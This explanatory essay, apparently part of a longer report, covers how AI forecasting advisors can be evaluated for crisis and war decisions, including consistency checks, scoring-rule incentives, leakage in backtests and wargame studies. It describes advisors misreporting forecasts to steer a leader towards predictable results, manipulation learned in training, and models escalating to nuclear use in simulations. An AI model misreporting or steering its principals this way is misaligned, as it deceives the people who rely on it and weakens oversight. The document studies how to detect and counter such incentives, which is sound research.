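Suppose a historian finds 40 cases in which one country massed troops on another's border, and 8 of them ended in invasion. That is a rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of 10–35%. In ten of the 40 cases, the two countries had fought before, as the prime minister's country and its neighbour have. Five of those ten ended in invasion, a rate of 50% with a 95% interval of 24–76%. The ten cases are more like the current crisis, but the rate estimated from them is less certain. If the historian kept only cases that matched the crisis in every detail, there would be no past cases left.

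No formula picks the right group of cases, but the prime minister can have her staff choose several reasonable groups before anyone looks at the results. That way, nobody can select the one that supports a favoured policy. If the groups give similar rates, the choice matters little. If the rates range from 5% to 50%, she should be suspicious of any advisor that states a precise figure without saying which cases it relied on.

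### Scoring the steps before a war

Wars usually come after other events that are more common and easier to score. Before an invasion, an army may call up reservists, move field hospitals forward and bring up fuel. The risk of a war can be split into such steps. If there is a 50% chance that the neighbour calls up reservists, a 40% chance that it then issues an ultimatum, and a 50% chance that it invades after that, the overall risk by this route is

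0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Forecasts of the early steps yield evidence much faster. If an advisor gives a 30% chance to steps that happen half the time, counting how often they happen will reveal the error after about 25 independent questions. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams prefers questions about quantities in the middle of the range to yes-or-no questions about rare events. An official could ask, for example, how many battalions will be near the border next Friday.

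Splitting a forecast into parts can also reveal a disagreement that doesn't show in the overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons by 2007. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two numbers. Both overall forecasts are therefore 18% and would have earned the same score. But the regime did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006, so the first person understood the weapons programme better and the second understood the regime better.

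The final step is the hardest to test. An advisor could predict troop movements very well and still be unable to predict whether the neighbour's leader will give the order. It is also hard to know in advance which early events lead towards a catastrophe. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such early proxies elusive and think ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks.

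### Checks that need no outcome

An official can catch some mistakes in a forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose the advisor puts the chance of a wider war at 2%. In a separate session, the official asks for the chance that there will be no wider war, and the advisor says 94%, which implies a 6% chance of one. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, because the chances of a wider war and no wider war should add up to 100%, not 96%. If the advisor sold bets at these prices, someone could spend $96 on two tickets, one for each outcome, that each paid $100 if correct, and make $4 whatever happened. The official can find this contradiction in minutes, without waiting to see how 140 possible wars turn out, but the check does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

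Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten automatic tests. One checks that an event is never more likely than something it implies, so an invasion by March cannot be more likely than an invasion by June. Another checks that the chance of mobilisation, multiplied by the chance of invasion given mobilisation, equals the chance of both. They measure each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market that adjusts its prices by a logarithmic rule. For a yes-or-no pair with stated probabilities a and b, it is

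−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, ten points too high, and score about 0.010, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. The advisor's answers of 2% and 94% add up to 96%, only four points too low, but score 0.011. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits rare events.

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose answers were known. Models that contradicted themselves less about conditional probabilities tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the yes-or-no check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check did not reliably predict accuracy. Part of the relationship exists because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts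 to pass one check did not reliably improve its accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

Models still contradict themselves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested questions well. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each question separately, and the probabilities it gave for a question and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. Adjusting the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Training a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the forecasts together improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the contradictions by 82–90%. When the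 small model wasn't given the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

A contradiction may therefore be most useful as a sign of where to look. An official who finds the 2% and the 94% can compare the evidence behind each answer and may discover that one left out an alliance that would bring in other countries.

Forecasts for different periods allow a looser check. If the risk of a nuclear war is 1% a year and stays constant, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Someone who says 1% for both the year and the century has probably not thought about the century. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the nuclear specialists came closest to this rule and were also the more accurate group. But real risks can rise or fall over time, so forecasts that break the rule may still be right. They are a reason to ask the advisor what it expects to change.

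## Why is a recommendation harder to score than a forecast?

The prime minister's advisor gave her two conditional forecasts: a 10% chance of invasion if she mobilises and a 30% chance if she does nothing. Suppose the true chances are 10% and 8%, so mobilising, which is expensive, makes an invasion slightly more likely. She believes the advisor and mobilises. Now only the 10% forecast can be scored, and it is exactly right. The 30% forecast, which persuaded her, was wrong, but nobody will find out what would have happened if she had done nothing.

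| Action | Advisor's forecast | True chance | Expected Brier score | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise | 10% | 10% | 0.090 | yes |
| Do nothing | 30% | 8% | 0.122 | never |

A longer record would not expose the mistake. If the same thing happened in 100 crises, the leader would mobilise every time, about 10 invasions would follow, and an auditor would find the advisor well calibrated. Election forecasts don't have this problem, because the election takes place whatever the forecaster says. A recommendation to mobilise depends on a judgment of what matters and on the difference between the risk if the leader mobilises and the risk if she doesn't, but she can observe the result of only one action.

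### Rewards for steering the leader

In this example, the advisor's mistake makes its expected score slightly worse. Honest forecasts would have led the prime minister to do nothing, and the advisor's expected score would have been 0.074. But in other cases an advisor can improve its score by misleading her.

Suppose that talks have a 50% chance of keeping the peace and an ultimatum has a 25% chance. If the advisor reports both numbers honestly, the leader opens talks, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If the advisor instead claims that talks have only a 20% chance, the leader sends the ultimatum, and the advisor's honest forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.19. The false claim improves the advisor's expected score but halves the chance of peace. Even a perfect forecaster scores worse on a coin toss than on a near-certainty, so rewarding accuracy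 also rewards the advisor for steering the leader towards predictable results.

The probabilities come from an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats with a different scoring rule. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. If the leader always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single expert will lead her to the best action.

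It is less clear that a language model would behave like this. If developers train it only on questions about past events, its forecasts cannot change those events, so the training does not directly reward steering. Hudson describes ways steering could still arise. A model might learn to choose between possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, or competition might favour the systems with the best records, including some that got those records by steering.

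An advisor may also have a stake in the decision. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that such an expert has a reason to misreport even if the decision has no effect on the event being forecast. The British air force had such a stake in 1942, when its forecasts about bombing influenced whether it kept its bombers.

### Why a leader would have to roll dice

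*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a leader can reward honest forecasts about every action only if she gives each action some chance, however small, of being the one she takes. If she has ruled out doing nothing, for example, the advisor earns the same score whatever it says about doing nothing.

She must also divide each score by the probability of the action she took. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant will skip. If every question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more, students do best by working equally hard on all of them.

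In the border crisis, the prime minister could commit to choosing at random, with a 99% chance of mobilising and a 1% chance of doing nothing. If that led to doing nothing, the score for the advisor's forecast about that option would count 100 times over. The advisor's average penalty for saying 30% instead of 8% would then be the same as if the prime minister tested that forecast every time.

No leader is likely to do this. If the advisor's figures were right and a war would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of doing nothing would add 200 deaths on average. If the dice came up for leaving the border undefended, the leader would have strong reason to ignore them, and an advisor that expected this would have no reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "possibly noncredible".

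The dice would also produce very little evidence. If she did nothing in ten crises and no invasion followed, that would cast serious doubt on a forecast of 30%, because the chance of that result under a correct forecast would be only 3%. But if she did nothing in one crisis out of a hundred, she would need about a thousand crises to collect those ten cases.

### Rewarding results instead

A leader who won't choose her action at random can ask for a recommendation and reward the advisor according to how things turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that this works if the advisor in effect holds shares in the result. Suppose the chance of invasion is 10% if she mobilises and 8% if she does nothing, an invasion would do 100 units of harm, and mobilising costs 5. The shares would lose 15 units on average if she mobilises and 8 if she does nothing, so an advisor that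 knew these chances would tell her to do nothing.

The leader can also learn how good a result the expert expects by offering shares at rising prices, since the expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that she cannot reward the expert for revealing anything else about the result, such as the exact chance of invasion. If she did, the expert would again have a reason to recommend whatever was easiest to predict.

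This arrangement requires the leader to put lives, territory and money on a single scale before she asks for advice. With an AI advisor, the shares would be a reward in training, and Hudson warns that this can go wrong if the outcome changes what she wants or whether she can report it honestly. Shares also don't correct honest mistakes, so an advisor that mistakenly believed the risk of doing nothing was 30% would still tell her to mobilise.

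Hudson's solution is to ask two advisors and give each its accuracy score minus the other's. Suppose one of them falsely says that talks have a 20% chance of keeping the peace, and the other honestly says 50%. If the leader goes by the more hopeful forecast for each action, she opens talks, and the first advisor can expect to lose, with a Brier score of 0.34 against 0.25, where lower is better. Neither advisor would gain by steering her towards a predictable result, because that would make forecasting equally easy for both. In small simulated environments, training models this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

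The proof assumes that both advisors know the true probabilities. If both wrongly believe that doing nothing carries a 30% risk, they get equal scores and the prime minister still mobilises.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A plain forecast, such as the chance of an invasion this month, may itself change what happens. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose the prime minister shares the advisor's forecast with her allies and it leaks. Embassies send their staff home, the neighbour's generals conclude that they are about to come under attack, and the danger grows. Suppose that, as a result,

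chance of invasion = 10% + half of the published forecast

Only a forecast of 20% is still true after publication, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. Its expected Brier score is 0.16. But if the advisor says 0%, the real chance falls to 10% and the expected score improves to 0.10. To get the best score, the advisor must therefore tell the prime minister that there is no danger when the risk is one in ten. If the starting figure were 40%, the honest forecast would be 80% and the best-scoring one would be 100%, which would raise the real risk to 90%.

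Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, under fairly mild assumptions. There can also be several honest forecasts. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the real chance of a run would then match the forecast. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally highly, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other probably ruins it.

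For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the rule has to punish errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. A more promising approach is to train the advisor to match each forecast to what happened after the previous one, without rewarding it for its influence on events. In the leak example, a first forecast of 50% would lead to a real risk of 35%, so the next forecast would be 35%, and the forecasts would eventually settle at 20%.

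A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose an advisor warns of a 60% chance that a neighbour will attack, allied troops move to the border in response, and the neighbour backs down. The advisor gets a poor Brier score of 0.36 for what may have been its most useful forecast. Asking for the risk both with and without the allied troops avoids this problem, but then only one of the two forecasts can be tested.

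### Why a good result does not show good advice

After the crisis, people will judge the advice by what happened. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one story, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The patient survived in some versions and died in others. The students knew the odds, so the result gave them no new information about whether the decision had been sensible. They still tended to rate the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, and they were more willing to let the same person decide for them. The students who were asked whether they should take the outcome into account said they should not.

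The prime minister cannot follow the advisor's reasoning, so unlike these students, she does learn something from the result. But one peaceful outcome is weak evidence. With the true chances of 10% and 8%, peace would follow bad advice to mobilise 90% of the time and good advice to do nothing 92% of the time. She may still believe that mobilising saved the country and trust the advisor more next time.

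### What can still be scored

Testing both options is much easier when the choice is small and comes up often. Suppose the government has 200 border posts and picks 100 at random to get extra patrols this month. The advisor puts the chance of an incursion at 10% for a post with extra patrols and 30% for one without. If the true chances are 10% and 8%, about 8 of the 100 posts without extra patrols will report an incursion, instead of the 30 the advisor forecast. One month is enough to expose the error, unless intruders move from one group of posts to the other.

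In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate, Felipe Csaszar argues for using AI where people can verify the results and feedback comes quickly, and for keeping human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, replies that routine choices such as marketing campaigns may leave enough data to learn from, but that it is unclear what a correct answer to a big decision would look like. Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar, adds that patterns which hold on average can miss what matters in a single case. An advisor's good record on patrols would show that it understands what patrols do, but would be weaker evidence that it understands mobilisation, which a foreign government may read as a threat.

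In a natural experiment, chance makes the assignment without anyone planning a test. During the Vietnam War, for example, the United States drafted young men by a lottery based on their birthdays. The economist Joshua Angrist later compared men with different lottery numbers and estimated that service had reduced white veterans' earnings in the early 1980s by about 15%. An advisor could forecast the results of new natural experiments before anyone analyses the data. This would test whether it can predict the effects of policies, but it would not directly test advice on decisions such as whether to mobilise, which governments don't make by lottery.

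In the mobilisation case, officials can test the reasons behind the forecast for doing nothing. An advisor that puts this risk at 30% presumably thinks the neighbour is already preparing an attack. Before the prime minister decides, her staff can ask the advisor how likely it is that satellites will show ammunition trains heading for the border within a day. Suppose the advisor says 70%, and the general staff, who think the troops are only on exercise, say 20%. If no trains appear, someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely should lower the probability of the advisor's account from 50% to 27%. The advisor can also forecast the neighbour's reaction in the first week after a mobilisation, but only the trains provide evidence about doing nothing, the option she may reject.

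Somebody also has to decide whether the predicted signs appeared. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that "no adviser should write the answer key used to evaluate it", and cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour text they recognise as their own. Officials should therefore write down what would count as an ammunition train before the satellite passes over, and should not let the advisor or another copy of it judge whether one appeared.

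## Can an AI advisor be tested on past crises?

Scored forecasts about wars build up slowly, but history already holds hundreds of crises with known outcomes. In a backtest, a model forecasts those outcomes as if from an earlier date. An auditor who needs 140 questions to tell a 2% risk from a 6% one could draw them from the last two centuries and have the advisor's answers by the evening. The prime minister could also choose cases that resemble her own. A backtest still shows only the result of the action that a government took. Unlike live forecasting, it is also prone to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model and inflates its score.

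### 20 October 1962

On Saturday 20 October 1962, President Kennedy cut short a campaign trip and met his advisers at the White House. Six days earlier, a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Some advisers wanted to blockade the island, and others wanted to bomb the sites and perhaps invade. Kennedy chose the blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

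A tester could give an AI advisor the intelligence reports and diplomatic messages that Kennedy had by 20 October. The tester could then ask what Kennedy should do, and how likely Moscow would be to agree to withdraw the missiles within two weeks of a blockade. But a modern language model has also trained on a great deal of information that Kennedy did not have.

| Later information | Public since | How it could help the model |
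|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev agreed to withdraw | 1962 | The model can recommend the blockade because peace followed it |
| *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir | 1969 | It can copy the arguments against an air strike |
| The president's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey | confirmed in 1989 | It can propose the bargain that helped to end the crisis |
| Secret White House tapes of the advisers' meetings | mostly the 1990s | It can repeat what the advisers said to each other |
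| Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons | 1992 | It can warn against an invasion on evidence that nobody in Washington had |

According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's committee during the Cuban missile crisis alone run to 43 hours and 260,000 words. An advisor that recommended a blockade, a private offer to remove US missiles from Turkey and no invasion would look wise, but it could have learned that answer by reading about the crisis.

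### How the outcome reaches the model

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several routes for leakage, mainly the model's training text, the search results it reads, and the tester's choice of questions.

The obvious way to stop a model from using what it read in training about a past crisis is to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on those settled afterwards. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of the gap. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

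Reading the model's explanation does not solve the problem. Among models trained to reason step by step, 98.8% of explanations mentioned nothing from after the pretended date, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 Brier points against 0.067).

Search results can also leak later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 questions from Metaculus and searched for pages dated before each question opened. At least one page contained major information from after that date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. A page gave away the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

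Web pages with old dates can reveal later events, because website owners update them without changing the date and sidebars show current headlines. One article from 2016 included a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which was the answer to the test question. A page can also give away an answer by not mentioning an event. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that there had been none by 2024.

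El Lahib and colleagues then tested a model on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, giving it different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as answering 50% every time, and improved to 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. Later information was also more common in the pages that Google returned for older questions, appearing in 46% of pages for 2021 questions and 27% for 2025 questions.

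A fixed archive of old documents avoids the problem of pages being updated later, but someone still has to choose which documents to use. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A historian assembling a file on October 1962 has the same difficulty, because it is hard to forget which reports turned out to matter.

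The choice of questions can leak the answer even if the documents are clean. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester in 2025 already has the answer, it must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest had this kind of flaw. In the Cuban case, a model can infer that the crisis did not destroy the United States, since people are still writing tests about it. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A tester should also pick the cases by a rule, such as every occasion in a given decade when one state massed troops on another's border. Otherwise testers will favor the crises that people remember over those that fizzled.

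Events after a model's training cutoff look safer for testing, but published cutoffs are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no record of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues still suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

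### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, the auditor suspects it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is uninformative. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could be in the training text. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd's forecasts.

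A model legitimately has better background information about the months around its training cutoff. As governments change after that, its information goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency, and it produces the same pattern as leakage.

Suppose an advisor's Brier score is 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Perhaps it would have scored 0.20 on the older questions too, and leakage accounts for the whole difference. Or perhaps it would have scored 0.10 honestly, because its information was fresher. In symbols,

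observed score = honest score − leakage

and the backtest reveals only the left-hand side. Zhang and Stadie prove that if leakage can only improve the score, and cannot affect questions settled after the cutoff, then any honest score from 0.10 up to the maximum of 1 fits the data equally well. Leakage could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.90. The top of that range is unrealistic, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25, but more questions would not narrow it. They would only make the 0.10 more precise.

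Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. If the older questions were harder, a model might have scored 0.27 on them without leakage, and leakage could have lowered that to 0.20, the same as its score on the newer questions.

This objection also applies to part of the evidence from Li, Wang and colleagues, whose 48% comes from comparing questions on either side of the cutoffs. Their better evidence comes from comparing two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text did not, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. Fresher background information may still explain some of the difference, but the models had instructions to ignore that as well.

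### A faint memory is enough

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly for leakage to distort its score. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards what happened:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w runs from 0, for no leakage, to 1, for complete recall. The pull shrinks the forecast's error to (1 − w) times its honest size. Because the Brier score squares the error, it falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value, and the share of the honest score that leakage removes is

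1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose an advisor that knew nothing about later events would give a 40% chance that Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles from Cuba within two weeks of a blockade. He did agree, so the outcome counts as 1.

| Leakage, w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the honest score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
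| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Using half of the leaked signal gives three quarters of the benefit. A forecast of 70% also would not raise suspicion, because it looks like a sensible expert's judgment.

The inflation on a question is the honest Brier score multiplied by w(2 − w). If the honest forecast was 95% for something that happened, its score was 0.0025, and even complete recall could improve it only by that amount. Leakage is therefore worst for events that surprised people at the time and that the training text covers heavily. Famous crises usually have both features, and they are the cases on which a leader would most want to test an advisor. An average across the whole backtest could hide this. If the test contained 95 obscure border disputes and 5 famous crises, the average leakage might be small even though the answers about the famous crises were almost worthless as evidence.

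Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on 95 million tokens (words or fragments of words), including news-style documents about forecasting questions. The training data was the same except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted an even larger effect on the hardest fifth, where the model absorbed less of what it read. Leaks about the Cuban crisis could have a larger effect than those in the experiment, because far more than 64 documents cover it.

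The formula assumes that leaked information always points towards the truth, which is not quite right for the Cuban missile crisis. For years the official story left out the explicit bargain over Turkey, so some of the training text says that firmness alone made Khrushchev back down. A model that learned this version would forecast the outcome well but might still give bad advice about how to reach it.

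Leakage can also lead a government to choose the wrong model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models prediction-market questions without letting them search. The large commercial models led the small ones by 35.8%, but their lead fell to 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training cutoff. The two sets of questions differed, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

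### Measuring leakage with outside information

Zhang and Stadie argue that backtests can be useful, but that an auditor needs some information beyond the scores, such as a precisely known training cutoff. Accuracy that comes from forecasting skill should change gradually over time, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in errors at that date is a sign of leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss some leakage when outcomes were almost certain before they became official.

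With this method, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 Brier points for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. In a separate comparison of four leading models, including GPT-5.5, no model showed a significant jump at its own cutoff, but effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11 could have gone undetected. None of this helps with the Cuban crisis, which happened more than sixty years before any current model's cutoff.

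Testers can also estimate leakage by comparing the advisor with a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the second model scores 0.17 on the older questions and 0.21 on the newer ones, while the advisor scores 0.10 and 0.20. Recency accounts for a change of 0.04, but the advisor's score changed by 0.10. The estimated leakage is the remaining 0.06, which makes the advisor's corrected score on the older questions 0.16. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that recency affects both models equally. A weak model may benefit less from fresh information, which makes the advisor's leakage look larger than it is. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, they found an apparent leakage of 0.055 in a model that showed no significant leakage when compared with a well-matched one.

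Rewording each question and comparing the answers can detect partial leakage but cannot measure it. The method also fails when the model has completely memorized the outcome, as it would have for Cuba.

### Removing the leaks

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a method for finding leaks in a model's answer. The system splits the model's explanation into separate claims and looks up when each became public. It then estimates how much each claim moved the forecast by asking the model again with different combinations of claims. Suppose three claims account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the movement in a forecast about Cuba, and the 30% claim is that Kennedy will secretly give up the missiles in Turkey. If only the other two claims were public by 20 October, the date of the forecast, the leakage rate is 30%.

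On 1,942 old questions, a Qwen model whose only safeguard was an instruction to respect the date had a leakage rate of 5.2%. Adding a date-filtered search raised the rate to 13.1%. Another system, TimeSPEC, discards the leaked claims, searches again and makes a new forecast from the claims that pass. It reduced the rate to 1.8%, while the Brier score worsened only slightly, from 0.146 to 0.161.

Accuracy fell only slightly, perhaps because the leaked claims mattered little or perhaps because the model kept using information that it did not write down. The results on simulated ignorance make the second explanation plausible, and the model that produces TimeSPEC's final forecast still has later events in its parameters. For Cuba, TimeSPEC would catch a mention of the short-range nuclear weapons, but not unexplained confidence that the blockade would work.

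A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the crisis. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls these "vintage" language models. The model it introduces has 13 billion parameters. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish, lists others, including Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

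Even these models can leak information from after their cutoff dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie could name the American president of 1936. Their own model, TypewriterLM, produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 despite its 1913 cutoff. They traced the leak to library records that date a journal by the year it began, which let later volumes into the training data. Such leaks were rare, affecting at most 0.1% of later events under a strict test that required the right year and some correct detail.

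The bigger problem is that these models are weak, because there is not enough old text to train one as capable as today's best. Under the same strict test, Talkie recalled 34.5% of the pre-cutoff events that Luo and colleagues asked about, and TypewriterLM only 6.2%. The closest match for the Cuban crisis is a family of models with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, but they have only 110 million parameters and their design suits analysing text, not writing advice. A government could test the 2013 version of ChronoGPT on Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, but it would learn little about the far stronger model it meant to use.

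Testers can also pick obscure crises or disguise famous ones. Few people wrote about obscure crises, so there is little leakage, but there may also be too few documents to give the advisor a realistic file. If a tester disguises the Cuban missile crisis by changing only the names, a model will probably still recognise a superpower that finds a rival's missiles on a nearby island. If the tester also removes the island, the missiles and Khrushchev's character, the model may not recognise the case, but the file will lack much of the information a good advisor would use.

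Changing one important fact may reveal more. The tester could tell the advisor that the missiles will be ready in six months instead of within days, or that Khrushchev has already rejected a bargain over Turkey. The advisor may be reciting history if its advice stays the same. A sensible change is some evidence of reasoning, although nobody can check the new advice against what happened.

### Crises that are still unfolding

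Testing a model on a war that began after its training cutoff avoids the risk that it learned the outcome in training. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used the conflict that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether the United Kingdom would become involved. For each moment, they gave the models news articles published before it, drawn from a pool that grew from 158 to 1,787 articles.

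On the eve of the strikes, the models' answers identified the danger of war but differed on diplomacy. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis, the American build-up had made it hard to back down. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Over the whole period, Li, Li and Zhou judged the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many actors. The models' forecasts also shifted from quick containment towards a longer war.

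These conclusions come mostly from reading the answers, and Li, Li and Zhou do not treat the 42 questions as a conventional test. They allowed at least a week for each event to happen, but an event that did not happen in that time may still happen later in the war. A forecast that Iran would disrupt shipping could look wrong after one week and right after three.

The study also shows how hard it is to keep later information out of such a test. Li, Li and Zhou chose the 11 moments partly by asking people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, so hindsight affected the questions. Their timeline dates Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader to 3 March, but an answer they quote for 28 February discusses it. Either later news got into the articles or the answer belongs to a different date.

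A government can avoid these problems by testing the advisor on crises as they happen. When a crisis starts, officials could write a standard list of questions, then seal the advisor's daily forecasts along with the files it used. They could do this for every crisis that meets a fixed definition, including those that don't involve their own country. This record would be free of leakage but slow to build.

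### Simulated crises

A model can't have memorized the outcome of an invented crisis, and researchers can run as many as they like. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

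Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, it won no games and rarely used nuclear weapons, but with one it won 75% of games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game.

The predictions can be scored immediately against the opponent's next move. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000 and a return to the starting position is 0, Claude's predictions in games without a deadline missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some of the worst mistakes came under a deadline. In one game, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats and predicted a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. But these scores measure how well one AI model predicts another,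 and a human leader may behave differently.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts on international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on research about past crises but removing details that would identify the crises. Each of eight models answered 9,514 versions of these scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either.

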